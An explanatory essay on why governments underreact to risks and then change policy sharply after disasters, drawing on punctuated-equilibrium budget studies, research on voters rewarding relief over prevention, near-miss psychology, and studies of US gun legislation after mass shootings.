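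In the chamber of 100, any law between 41 and 60 is stuck in ordinary times. A law that began at 60 could lose 19 points of its effect, and 60 members would vote to restore some of it only once the law fell below 41. Drift can therefore continue for a long time without a response and then make a large response possible, even if the event that finally prompts it is fairly small.

### Long calm and sudden change

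Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones proposed a general theory of this pattern in 1993, after tracing American policy on subjects such as nuclear power, pesticides and tobacco over several decades. *Punctuated-Equilibrium Theory* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2006) summarises it as an attempt to explain why policy is usually stable but occasionally departs sharply from the past.

In quiet periods, a small circle of officials, specialists and firms runs a policy area with little outside interest. They share a favourable view of the policy and answer small complaints with small corrections. This arrangement breaks down when critics spread a less favourable view and find a court, committee or agency willing to hear them. Each success then attracts more critics. American nuclear power went through this before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. By then, Congress had abolished both the Atomic Energy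 Commission and the congressional committee that had protected the industry.

Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009) compare policy change to an earthquake in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*. Friction holds two plates in place while pressure builds, and when they slip, the accumulated pressure makes the slip violent without any sudden extra push. On this view, people may credit a disaster for a law that years of unanswered problems had made likely.

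Most of the statistical evidence comes from budgets, because researchers can compare spending across subjects and years. If governments adjusted spending in proportion to many unrelated problems, the yearly changes should roughly follow a bell curve, with many moderate changes and hardly any extreme ones. *The shape of the budget* (Cavalieri, 2025) examined thirty European countries from 1995 to 2022. In broad spending categories, half of the yearly changes were between a 1.75 per cent cut and a 6.5 per cent rise, but one in twenty was a cut of more than 12.9 per cent and another one in twenty was a rise of more than 22.1 per cent. In a bell curve with the same middle half, those limits would be a cut of about 8 per cent and a rise of about 12 per cent.

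Baumgartner and colleagues tested 32 series of government and political activity in the United States, Denmark and Belgium. They measured L-kurtosis, which is about 0.12 for a bell curve and higher for distributions with taller peaks and longer tails. Budgets had the highest values: 0.48 for American spending categories, 0.49 for Danish appropriations and 0.64 for Belgian budgets. Increases were more abrupt than reductions, which fits Peters and Hogwood's finding that government activity stays high after public concern has passed.

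These figures are good evidence that governments underreact for long periods and then make large changes, but much weaker evidence that veto points are the reason. Denmark has one chamber and no presidential veto, yet its budgets are about as jumpy as American ones. Rey, Epp and Baumgartner (2015), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgeting in Authoritarian and Democratic Brazil*, found that Brazil's budgets became modestly less jumpy after the country democratised, perhaps because democratic governments receive more information about what is going wrong. In Cavalieri's estimates, stronger second chambers were associated with smaller extreme cuts and increases, as Tsebelis would expect, whereas a simple friction theory would predict more extreme changes. The common cause may be limited attention, since every government faces more problems than its leaders can deal with at once.

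The shape of the curve proves less than some researchers hoped. Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues proposed in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* that budget changes everywhere follow a power law, a specific type of curve with very long tails. Fatke (2019) retested American data in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods* and found that other long-tailed curves fitted equally well. Only about 60 of the 204 observations of total spending lay in the relevant part of the curve.

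A more basic objection, raised in PoliSciData's *Heavy-Tailed Policy Changes*, is that the usual test assumes the inputs to government vary by about the same amount in every period, but measures of public opinion do not vary so evenly. If calm decades alternate with turbulent ones, even a government that responded in exact proportion to its inputs would make many tiny policy changes and a few huge ones.

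Budgets are also different from safety rules. American statutes scored 0.25 in the comparison, the same as presidential elections, but that series counts the laws Congress passed on each subject and doesn't measure how strict they were. The budget evidence fits the idea that disasters sometimes lead to large changes, but doesn't show how often. *Systemic Dynamics of Policy Change* (2019), which covers 13 European countries from 1980 to 2013, found that economic crises made large changes less likely in policy areas remote from the economy, but more extreme when they happened. If a disaster happens during a recession, ministers may already be occupied with the economy.

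### Inertia as a safeguard

Many people regard this slowness as a virtue. Baumgartner and colleagues note that the framers of the American constitution did not want government to react to every small shift in opinion. Brady and Volden call gridlock an instrumental part of American government, which leaders sustain partly to "thwart foolish inadvertencies". There is also an economic argument that a government may get more compliance if it can't easily reverse its rules. A railway, for example, has little reason to invest in better brakes if it expects the next administration to drop the requirement. Tsebelis adds that people's opinion of stability tends to depend on whether they like the existing policy.

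Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act of 1991 is a well-known example of hasty legislation. After several savage attacks, the government took the bill through all its House of Commons stages in one day. The act restricted a few types of dog, chiefly the pit bull terrier, and at first required courts to order the destruction of dogs kept illegally. Parliament gave the courts more discretion in 1997. Klaassen and colleagues (1996) compared bite injuries at one hospital before the act and two years after it, and concluded that it had done little to protect the public. Data from one hospital are weak evidence, but the case supports the worry that a governing majority facing few veto points can legislate too hastily.

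The United States has many institutional checks on legislation, but they did not slow the Patriot Act. The Senate passed it by 98 votes to 1, and President Bush signed it 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The government later relied on one section of the act to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. In 2014 the federal Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported that it had found no case in which that programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States.

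The defence of inertia has a serious weakness. A 60-vote rule makes bills hard to pass in ordinary times, when lawmakers have time to examine them, but does little to stop them just after a shock, when lawmakers don't. Once the alarm fades, the rule makes a foolish law as hard to repeal as a wise one.

Famous failures are also unrepresentative of hurried laws. In March 1933, with banks closed across the United States, Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act within a day, before most members had seen a printed copy. According to the economist William Silber, Americans returned more than half of their hoarded cash within two weeks of the banks reopening. Treasury officials had worked on much of the plan under the previous president. The aviation security rules of 2001 also drew on earlier proposals. Speed seems most dangerous when lawmakers also have to devise the remedy.

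Legislatures can limit the damage from haste by giving an emergency law an expiry date. The telephone records section of the Patriot Act had one, and the approaching deadline in 2015 helped opponents end bulk collection. But an expiry date also removes the protection that a voting threshold gives a good law. In the chamber of 100, if the law of 49 expired after opinion fell back, the old law of 42 would return and member 41 would block the renewal.

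## Why voters and officials undervalue prevention

In the chamber of 100, the law changed when a disaster moved every member's preferences. Real lawmakers also respond to what they think voters will reward. American voters seem to have rewarded presidents for paying people after a disaster, but not for taking steps beforehand to limit the damage.

### Relief wins votes

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in about 3,100 counties. It separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control works and earthquake planning. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

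Counties that flood often may differ from others in ways that also affect how people vote. Healy and Malhotra therefore compared each county with itself at other elections, adjusting for national swings, disaster damage and how the president's party had done there in the previous election. This let them test whether the party did better than expected where spending had risen.

An increase in relief spending from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in the incumbent party's share of the county's vote. Healy and Malhotra separately estimated that a 1 per cent rise in total relief, about $122 million over four years, would win some 4,500 votes nationally, or one for every $27,000. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero, with a margin of error small enough to rule out a reward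 as large as the one for relief.

Only relief paid directly to individuals won votes. Debris clearance and other help for whole communities had no detectable effect. Since just 0.4 per cent of preparedness money went to individuals, it is hard to tell whether voters were indifferent to preparedness or just preferred direct payments. Spending over three years had about the same effect as spending in the last year before an election, so short memories do not seem to explain why voters failed to reward preparedness. Voters gave no more credit for large projects, or for projects that one president both started and finished.

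Healy and Malhotra also found that a 1 per cent increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles was associated with about 0.1 per cent less damage in the next cycle. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle and two cycles of preparedness cost $670 million, so they estimated that each dollar spent prevented about $7.37 of damage in a single cycle. After allowing for interest and for works wearing out, they put the total benefit at about $15 per dollar. Malhotra, writing on the political science site Good Authority about America's poor preparation for a pandemic, cited Benjamin Franklin's saying that an ounce of prevention is worth a pound of cure, which is a similar ratio of 1 to 16.

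Statistical error alone gives the estimate a range of roughly $1.60 to $13 per dollar spent for the first cycle. The estimate is also an average over the projects the government chose to fund, and the next project on the list would probably prevent less. Still, even the low end of the range is a good return.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, accept that preparedness won few votes but doubt that voters are indifferent to it. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69 per cent said prevention should take priority over relief, and 20 per cent said the reverse. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also put prevention first. Respondents then rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Extra spending on prevention raised the share who would "definitely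 vote for" the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for extra spending on relief.

People who favour prevention in a survey may not vote for it, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at state referendums. Voters approved 82 per cent of those devoted to disaster preparedness, compared with 75 per cent of similar referendums on all subjects. But there were only eleven preparedness measures, and one more defeat would have brought their approval rate below 75 per cent.

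Healy and Malhotra think voters don't reward prevention because they hear about relief but seldom about prevention. A programme called Project Impact gives this some support. In the late 1990s the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) gave selected communities $500,000 or $1 million each for preparedness, and involved local businesses and residents in the work. Healy and Malhotra report that the Democrats' change in vote share between 1996 and 2000 was 1.9 points better in those communities than elsewhere, although other differences between the communities could account for it. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day an earthquake struck the Seattle area.

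Both studies can be right. The survey explained prevention to its respondents, whereas most voters in a presidential election had probably never heard of their county's flood works. Politicians may also misjudge the public. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. A legislator who believes that has little reason to publicise a new levee, so voters don't hear about it and can't reward anyone for it.

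### Spending that voters cannot judge

Voters may also have a good reason to distrust a politician who spends heavily on prevention. Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, built a mathematical model of elections in which voters are fully rational but cannot see politicians' motives. Prevention costs money now and reduces the harm from a later disaster. In most years a useless levee looks much like a useful one, which makes levees attractive to a politician who wants to give contracts to friends.

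A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that 80 per cent of politicians are honest and that a worthwhile project comes up in half of all terms. Honest politicians build only worthwhile projects, while corrupt ones always build something. Out of 100 politicians, 40 honest and 20 corrupt ones will build, so a voter who sees a new project should conclude that the incumbent has a two in three chance of being honest. An untried challenger has a four in five chance, so the voter prefers the challenger.

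Honest politicians who want to stay in office will anticipate this and turn down even good projects. Corrupt ones will do the same if they value the office more than the contracts. Voters then learn nothing bad about anyone and re-elect the incumbent, as in Gailmard and Patty's model, where voters re-elect incumbents at very high rates despite being certain that they underspend on prevention.

If this is the main problem, trustworthy outside assessments of projects should help, because an honest politician could use them to prove that a levee is needed. They would do much less to persuade a voter who only wants a cheque. Healy and Malhotra's slightly negative estimate for preparedness does not settle the matter, because it is compatible with voters punishing preparedness spending mildly or not at all.

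Respondents in Gilens and colleagues' survey did not find the risk of corruption an especially good reason to prefer relief. But the survey had told them that prevention is "when government spends ahead to prevent a future disaster", which removed the doubt about the spending's purpose on which Gailmard and Patty's model depends. According to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short, one of the survey's authors, has told officials that a backlash is unlikely if the spending is not wasteful, both parties support it and officials explain why it is needed. The voters in Gailmard and Patty's model cannot check whether the spending is wasteful.

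### Learning from one disaster

Support for prevention also depends on how likely people think another disaster is. After one rare disaster, a sensible person should raise their estimate moderately and then lower it slowly.

Suppose someone puts the chance of a disaster at 2 per cent a year, as confidently as if she had seen one in 50 years of watching. If a disaster happens the next year, her estimate rises to two in 51 years, or about 3.9 per cent a year. After ten quiet years it falls to two in 61, or about 3.3 per cent. It would take 49 quiet years in all to return to 2 per cent.

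Statisticians call this the gamma-Poisson model. The Poisson part assumes that disasters happen independently of one another at a constant average rate. The gamma part describes how unsure the person is about that rate, using two numbers that work like past experience: *a* disasters in *b* years. To get the new estimate, she adds the disasters she has since observed to *a*, adds the years she has since watched to *b*, and divides the first total by the second. After *k* disasters in *t* years:

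estimated yearly rate = (*a* + *k*) / (*b* + *t*)

Here *a* is 1 and *b* is 50. One disaster in one year gives 2/51, and ten more quiet years give 2/61. The answer depends heavily on how confident the person was to begin with:

| Confidence worth | Estimate before | Just after one disaster | After ten quiet years | Share of the rise that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years of data | 2% | 10.9% | 5.7% | 42% |
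| 50 years of data | 2% | 3.9% | 3.3% | 67% |
| 500 years of data | 2% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 78% |

A large jump followed by a quick decline is therefore reasonable for someone who knew very little, but harder to defend in a place with a long record of disasters.

Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, used purchases of federal flood insurance to study how Americans respond to floods. Homeowners decide each year whether to buy or renew a policy, and a flood does not raise the premium, so changes in the number of policies give a rough idea of how worried people are. In communities hit by a major flood between 1990 and 2007, the number of policies per person rose by 8 per cent in the year of the flood and was 9 per cent above its pre-flood level a year later. It then declined steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer detect an effect.

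A 9 per cent rise in policies does not mean a 9 per cent rise in perceived risk, since many people would not buy insurance at either level of risk. The declines are easier to compare. After ten quiet years, the person in the example keeps two-thirds of the increase in her perceived risk, whereas the floods' effect on insurance was no longer detectable by then.

For a closer comparison, Gallagher applied a formula of the same form to flood records from 1958 onwards. If homeowners had given every past flood equal weight, their reaction would generally have been smaller at first but lasted longer. A model that gave older floods less weight fitted better. In a later summary (Gallagher, 2014), he contrasted this with research on a cluster of cancer cases, where people seemed to use all the evidence. Those cases all occurred within three years, while the floods were spread over decades.

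Some of the apparent forgetting may come from people moving house. Gallagher calculated that an average of 5.5 per cent of people migrated each year, and found that a model in which residents counted only the floods since they arrived could also match the pattern. Insurance take-up fell faster after a flood in growing communities, as this explanation predicts, but the initial reaction was no stronger in counties with more newcomers.

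Insurance take-up also rose in communities that escaped a flood but shared a television market with a flooded community, by about a third as much as in the flooded places. The rise was no greater where the two places had similar flood histories, although a flood in a similar place should be more informative. People were apparently responding to the news coverage without considering how far it applied to them, and such coverage soon ends.

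### Near misses as proof of safety

A near miss is also evidence, but people can draw the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose dangerous storms approach a city three times in 50 years on average and one in three hits it, so the yearly risk is again about 2 per cent. If a storm approaches and turns away by luck, the city has learned that such storms may be more common than it thought. With the same confidence as before, its estimate should rise to about 2.6 per cent, because four storms have now approached in 51 years and a third of them would be expected to hit. Somebody who records only another year without a disaster will instead lower the estimate slightly. This assumes the one-in-three chance is known. If it is not, a miss is also some evidence that the city is safer than people feared.

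In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff to rate the manager of a space mission. Participants rated a manager whose mission had escaped failure by luck about as highly as one whose mission had simply succeeded, and much more highly than one whose mission had failed. In further experiments, people who had read about a near miss chose riskier options than people who had not.

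Experts made the same mistake. Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* describes experiments by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin with members of the public and with specialists in risk and natural disasters. In both groups, people who had escaped flood damage by chance chose less flood insurance than others, and some chose none. People who had escaped a hurricane were less willing to evacuate for the next one, even when their information suggested a high risk.

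The effect of a near miss depends on whether it shows obvious signs of harm. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), people who read about a near miss with no bad consequences became more optimistic and took fewer precautions. A near miss with obvious signs of harm did not have this effect. People may therefore be reassured by a bomb that fails to explode but not by one that wrecks an empty building. Governments usually decide in groups, and an article on PreventionWeb leaves open which experience has more influence when some members have had reassuring near misses and others frightening ones.

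Most of these experiments used imaginary situations. In *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2024) studied a real near miss. They interviewed 871 Floridians in flood-prone areas during the five days in 2019 when Dorian threatened the state, and questioned 255 of the same households again some months after the storm had missed. People were less worried the second time, but this is weaker support than it seems, because anyone would worry less once a hurricane had gone. The study didn't measure their worry before Dorian threatened, so it may still have been higher at the second interview than in an ordinary month.

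Organisations can also grow used to warning signs that nothing bad has followed.

### When people overreact

People sometimes exaggerate small probabilities and sometimes neglect them entirely, as the American Economic Association (2016) noted in an article on Gallagher's work. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote about the exaggeration in "Probability Neglect" (2002), arguing that when a possible outcome arouses strong feelings, people focus on how bad it would be and pay little attention to how unlikely it is. They may then demand protection from a very unlikely danger, and a government may provide it.

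Sunstein drew on an experiment by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. People would typically pay $1 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99 per cent chance. To avoid the same chances of a painful electric shock, they would typically pay $7 and $10. The shock was 99 times as likely in the second case, but people would pay only $3 more to avoid it. The choices were hypothetical and did not involve voting on laws, but the experiment suggests why telling people that an attack is very unlikely may not calm those who can picture it.

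Overreaction can cause deaths as well as waste money. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more people died on American roads in the year after the September 2001 attacks because they drove instead of flying. Other researchers have disputed how much of the increase in road deaths came from fear of flying. The FAA worried that families would also switch from flying to driving when it declined to require infant seats. Healy and Malhotra suggest that the government may have focused too much on airline security after the attacks. They point out that passengers can see airport checks, while most preparation for natural disasters goes largely unnoticed.

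Neglect is likely to be a bigger problem than overreaction before the first disaster, when the danger is hard to picture, and after near misses that leave no damage. Overreaction is more likely in the months after a disaster that many people watched and could imagine happening to them, especially if the remedy is visible and somebody else seems to be paying. After several quiet years, neglect is likely to return. These predictions combine mostly American findings about insurance, spending and hypothetical choices, and researchers have not tested them together.

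Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, fits the sequence fairly well. Experts had described the weak levees of California's Central Valley as a "ticking time bomb" before Katrina, and in 2006 64 per cent of Californian voters approved $4.1 billion in borrowing for flood control. Support reached 67 per cent in Los Angeles County, where few people would benefit directly. In New Orleans, 30 per cent of residents named levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two rebuilding priorities in late 2006. By mid-2008 only 2 per cent named hurricane protection as the top concern, though the polls asked different questions, which probably explains some of the fall. Healy and Malhotra note that Katrina was an exception to their finding that voters reward relief spending, since the Republicans lost heavily in the next two elections despite more than $94 billion in federal aid to the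 Gulf Coast.

People can overreact to a disaster and still have too little protection. Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke cite estimates that more than two-thirds of American properties exposed to flooding have no insurance. If homeowners had too little insurance before a flood, the rush to buy policies afterward may bring some of them closer to the right amount, and the later decline does more harm than the rush. Public attention can also fade while officials spend years writing a preventive rule. The FAA issued its rule on fuel tanks twelve years after the TWA 800 crash, when most people had probably stopped thinking about exploding tanks.

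## What US lawmakers did after mass shootings

Most Americans have an opinion on gun law, unlike the design of aircraft fuel tanks, and lawmakers can hardly avoid the subject after a mass shooting. The United States has also had enough mass shootings, and has enough legislatures, for researchers to estimate the effects of the shootings.

### Fifty legislatures over 25 years

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin studied all 50 states from 1990 to 2014 in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2019; final version in the *Journal of Public Economics*, 2020). They found 20,409 gun bills in a legal database, of which 3,199 became law. They counted an event as a mass shooting if it killed at least four people and was unrelated to gangs, other crime or a domestic dispute.

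Mass shootings caused about 0.1 per cent of US gun deaths between 1989 and 2014. They killed 940 people, out of 856,897 who died by firearm, according to Poliquin, Luca and Malhotra's slides on *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*. More than half of all gun deaths in that period were suicides.

Luca and colleagues compared each state's gun legislation in the year after a mass shooting with its legislation in other years, and with what other states were doing at the time. The first comparison allows for states that always pass many gun laws, and the second for national trends. Their model has the form

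expected number of bills = exp(state + year + *β* × shooting last year + other factors)

where *β* measures the effect of a shooting. For bills introduced, *β* was about 0.143, and since exp(0.143) is 1.15, a mass shooting raised the number of bills by 15 per cent. The average state considered 16 gun bills a year, so this means two or three more. The method works only if shootings don't tend to happen when a state was about to change its gun laws anyway. Of 32 characteristics of states that the researchers checked, only unemployment predicted a shooting, and invented shootings assigned at random had no effect.

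Deadlier shootings and those with more television coverage led to more bills, though the deadliest shootings also got the most coverage. Luca and colleagues estimated that one death in a mass shooting had as much effect on the number of bills as 125 ordinary gun homicides. That ratio is very uncertain, because they could not distinguish the effect of ordinary homicides from zero.

What became law depended on which party controlled the legislature. In the published version, as UCLA Anderson Review's *The Odd History of Gun Legislation Following Mass Shootings* summarises it, Republican legislatures passed 120 per cent more laws loosening gun restrictions in the year after a mass shooting. Luca and colleagues found no significant effect on loosening laws under Democrats, or on tightening laws under either party. The coefficients and standard errors in their 2019 working paper imply these 95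 per cent ranges:

| In the year after a mass shooting | Estimated change | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Gun bills, all states | +15% | +1% to +32% |
| Loosening laws, Republican legislature | about +120% | +34% to +270% |
| Loosening laws, Democratic legislature | −22% | −63% to +68% |
| Tightening laws, Republican legislature | about 0% | −37% to +59% |
| Tightening laws, Democratic legislature | +1% | −24% to +33% |

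The non-significant result therefore does not rule out an effect of mass shootings on tightening laws. Democratic legislatures may have passed a third more tightening laws, or a quarter fewer. After shootings with ten or more deaths, both Democratic and Republican legislatures passed significantly more of them. Luca and colleagues mention this only in a footnote, because it rests on just 11 cases, each a single state in a single year.

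The doubling of loosening laws is also small in absolute terms. The average state passed one such law every four years, so even in Republican states, where they were more common, a shooting led to less than one extra law on average. Over the whole period, states passed almost three tightening laws for every loosening one, and the estimated effect of a shooting is far too small to make loosening laws the majority in the average state. UCLA Anderson Review is therefore wrong to say that laws passed after a mass shooting were more likely to loosen restrictions than to tighten them.

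A count of laws also doesn't show how much each law matters. The instructions for classifying the laws gave a new felony of firing a gun near a school as an example of tightening, and a cut in the minimum age for buying a handgun from 21 to 18 as an example of loosening. Each counts as one law, though the second would affect far more people. Two people classified each law from a summary, and they disagreed about 1,518 of the 3,199. The results on loosening and tightening use only the laws on which they agreed.

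Finally, the method can miss a national response. New York and Maryland tightened their gun laws after the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, but the method did not count those laws as an effect of a mass shooting, because the shooting was in another state.

### How individual legislators voted

A legislature can change its laws after a shooting because members change their minds or because gun bills come up more often. Chen and Kappelman (2026) tested whether members change their minds in *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?* The Giffords Law Center, which campaigns for gun control, had classified about 15,300 state bills as strengthening gun laws, weakening them or neutral. Chen and Kappelman combined these ratings with voting records to score 14,585 state legislators on gun policy for each year from 2011 to 2022. They compared 90 legislators who had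 a mass shooting in their district with legislators who never had one.

Legislators' scores shifted by an average of 0.024 on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.73, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out an average shift of more than about a fifth of a standard deviation. Chen and Kappelman also found no shift when they looked separately at Democrats, Republicans, school shootings, the deadliest shootings, and legislators up to 100 miles away. The affected districts did not go on to elect legislators with different views.

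The apparent exception was John McKinney, the Republican leader in the Connecticut senate, who represented Sandy Hook and helped to negotiate a strict state gun law in 2013. His score moved a long way towards gun control, but shifts that large were just as common among other legislators when there had been no shooting. Almost all of the change is also dated 2012, although the shooting did not happen until 14 December of that year.

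Chen and Kappelman interviewed five Californian legislators whose districts had had a mass shooting. Several felt a duty to act. One Republican recalled party leaders warning that speaking about gun control would make the seat cost "$1,000,000 per Tweet" to defend, though the researchers could not confirm this.

Like the study of state laws, this study could not detect the effect of a shooting that moved legislators everywhere by the same amount. But the two sets of results are consistent. After a mass shooting, legislatures consider more gun bills, members vote much as they would have anyway, and the majority party gets more of what it already wanted. Unlike the members of the chamber of 100 after their disaster, American legislators do not seem to move together towards stricter gun law.

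### Whether shootings change public opinion

Researchers disagree about whether voters respond more than their representatives. *Mass shootings and public support for gun control* (Newman and Hartman, 2019) found that people who lived nearer to a mass shooting were more likely to favour stricter gun laws. David Barney and Brian Schaffner reanalysed part of the data, a survey that questioned the same people more than once, and found an average effect close to zero. Schaffner explained in *Why Mass Shootings Don’t Lead to Gun Control* (Tufts Now, 2019) that Democrats near a shooting had become more supportive of gun control and Republicans more opposed. He thought people were following what their own party's politicians said in the debate afterwards.

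Newman and Hartman replied in *Accounting for Pre-Treatment Exposure in Panel Data* (2019) that 70 per cent of the people whom Barney and Schaffner counted as newly exposed had already lived within 100 miles of another mass shooting in the previous ten years, so their views might have changed then. When they excluded people exposed in the previous five years, a shooting raised the odds of supporting stricter laws by 27 or 41 per cent, depending on the model. When they excluded people exposed in the previous ten years, the increase in one model was only 5 per cent and not statistically significant.

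Which result to use depends partly on the question. Newman and Hartman's reply is about the effect of a first shooting nearby. But so many Americans have already lived near a shooting that Barney and Schaffner's estimate of roughly no average change may be more useful for predicting what will happen after the next one.

In September 2016 a gunman killed five people at a shopping mall in Burlington, Washington. Less than seven weeks later, the state voted on a "red flag" law, which lets a court temporarily take guns from someone judged dangerous. In *Exposure to Mass Shootings and Voting Directly on Gun Policy*, Markarian and Newman (2024) compared voting districts using their results in a 2014 referendum on background checks. Support for the red flag law was about 3 percentage points higher within five miles of the mall than in similar places elsewhere, and the difference faded with distance.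 The measure passed with 69 per cent of the vote, so the shooting did not decide the result.

Three points could decide a close referendum, but elections for office depend on many other issues. Markarian and Newman accept earlier findings that mass shootings do not raise the Democratic share of the vote. Hedrih (2025), *Mass shootings increase local voter turnout but do not shift presidential choices*, reports on a later study, which found that turnout rose near mass shootings, especially in heavily Democratic areas, where extra votes are least likely to change who wins.

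### Congress after Sandy Hook and Uvalde

The Sandy Hook gunman killed twenty children and six staff. President Obama asked Congress for stricter gun laws, and in April 2013 the Senate voted on a proposal by Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican, both gun owners with high ratings from the National Rifle Association (NRA). The proposal would have extended background checks to sales at gun shows and over the internet, but it won only 54 of the 60 votes it needed. A ban on assault weapons, meaning certain military-style semi-automatic guns, got 40. Republicans controlled the House of Representatives, so the background check proposal might well have failed there even if the Senate had required only a simple majority.

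In May 2022 an 18-year-old killed nineteen children and two teachers at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas, ten days after a gunman killed ten people at a grocery store in Buffalo, New York. Poliquin, one of three researchers who had studied state gun laws, wrote soon afterwards that action in Congress "remains elusive" and that a major law would probably need support from ten Republican senators. A month after the Uvalde shooting, President Biden signed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, which fifteen Republican senators had supported. The Stanford Daily's *Pro-gun groups spend big in elections after school shootings, researchers find* (2026) calls it the most far-reaching federal gun safety law in nearly 30 years.

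The act requires extra checks on gun buyers under 21, creates federal offences of gun trafficking and buying a gun for someone barred from having one, and extends a ban on gun ownership to more people convicted of domestic violence. It also pays for mental health care, school safety and state programmes such as red flag laws. It does not raise the minimum age for buying a rifle or require checks on all private sales. Most Republican senators opposed both measures.

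The gun provisions are still law, but some of the spending has been less secure. In April 2025 the Education Department moved to end about $1 billion in school mental health grants funded by the act, and a group of states sued. The requirement to ask state and local authorities about buyers under 21, one of the act's main preventive measures, expires in September 2032 unless Congress renews it. That is just over ten years after the act passed, about when the measure would count as lasting regulation.

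### Florida after Parkland

In February 2018 a 19-year-old killed 17 people at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, Florida. Republicans held the governorship and both chambers of the legislature, and Florida had long been one of the states where the NRA was most successful. Three weeks later, Governor Rick Scott signed a law that raised the minimum age for buying any gun to 21, imposed a three-day wait on most purchases, banned bump stocks (devices that make a semi-automatic rifle fire faster) and created a red flag procedure. The law also paid for armed staff in schools, and the NRA sued the day it was signed.

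Several things helped the bill pass. The legislature was in session, so it could act while students from the school were lobbying in the state capital. Scott was about to run for the US Senate. The gunman had bought his rifle legally at 18, and people who knew him had warned the FBI and the local police, so the age limit and the red flag procedure both addressed things that had gone wrong. The bill also included money for armed staff, which gave Republicans something to support.

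The law has lasted eight years. The Florida House voted in 2023, 2024 and 2025 to lower the age for buying rifles back to 18, but the Senate did not agree, and a federal appeals court upheld the age limit in 2025. But Florida loosened other gun rules, letting classroom teachers carry guns at school in 2019 and letting people carry concealed guns without a permit in 2023. Luca and colleagues cite the 2019 law as an example of Republicans loosening gun laws after a shooting, but do not mention the restrictions the same party had passed a year earlier.

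Other states have tightened their laws since 2014, when the study's data end. According to UCLA Anderson Review, states passed 42 laws tightening gun control in 2020 and 14 loosening it. More than 400 cities and towns have passed resolutions opposing enforcement of gun control laws, so some of these laws may have less effect than their wording suggests.

### Why gun laws seldom tighten

The constitution explains less of the failure to tighten gun laws than it seems to, though it is the most obvious obstacle. The Supreme Court first recognised an individual right to own a gun in 2008, so no such ruling existed for 18 of the 25 years that Luca and colleagues studied. The ruling also allowed many restrictions, and courts later upheld most of those that gun owners challenged. Wider background checks would very probably have survived a legal challenge in 2013. In June 2022 the Supreme Court made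 strict state laws harder to keep by ruling that gun laws must be consistent with the country's historical tradition of regulation.

The Senate's 60-vote rule stopped the Manchin–Toomey proposal and helps explain why the 2022 act was modest. But state legislatures pass most bills by simple majority, and they have not regularly tightened gun laws after shootings either.

Party sorting explains more. In May 1994 the House passed a ban on assault weapons by two votes, with 38 Republicans in favour and 77 Democrats against. The ban that Congress enacted that year expired after ten years. In July 2022 the House passed another, with only two Republicans in favour and five Democrats against, but the Senate never took it up. Schaffner points out that few members of Congress now represent competitive districts, so many worry more about their party's primary voters than about the general public. In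 Texas after Uvalde, according to ProMarket, two Republican representatives voted to advance a bill raising the age for buying semi-automatic rifles to 21, but the bill died. One of the two, Justin Holland, lost his primary in 2024, although opponents had also attacked him over other votes.

Politicians have some reason to distrust polls on background checks, because support is much lower when people vote on an actual law. Chen and Kappelman cite a 2022 Gallup survey in which 92 per cent of adults, including 90 per cent of Republicans, favoured background checks on all gun sales, which makes lawmakers' inaction look like a simple failure of democracy. But in 2016 a proposal for background checks on private sales passed in Nevada with just over 50 per cent of the vote and failed in Maine with about 48 per cent.

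Gun owners are also much better organised than people who want stricter laws. In *Disarmed* (2006), the political scientist Kristin Goss argued that the United States had not developed much of a mass movement against its high level of gun violence because campaigners had lacked steady funding, had presented gun control as a technical matter of crime policy, and had pursued ambitious national laws when smaller local victories would have given volunteers something to do. Luca and colleagues cite her finding that gun control groups had less than a tenth of the NRA's membership. Under Mancur Olson's theory, gun owners should be hard to organise because there are many millions of them. The NRA overcame this partly as he described, by offering members training, magazines and insurance.

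Matthew Lacombe, another political scientist, thinks the NRA's main achievement was to make owning a gun part of people's identity. He compared decades of editorials in its magazine with gun owners' letters to newspapers, and found that the letters came to describe gun owners as the editorials did, as law-abiding, patriotic citizens under threat. People who see themselves this way will write to a legislator about a minor bill in a quiet year. *Firearm Safety in a Country of Arms* cites evidence that interest in gun reform peaks within four days of a mass shooting, while conservative gun owners vote reliably and punish politicians for even modest reforms.

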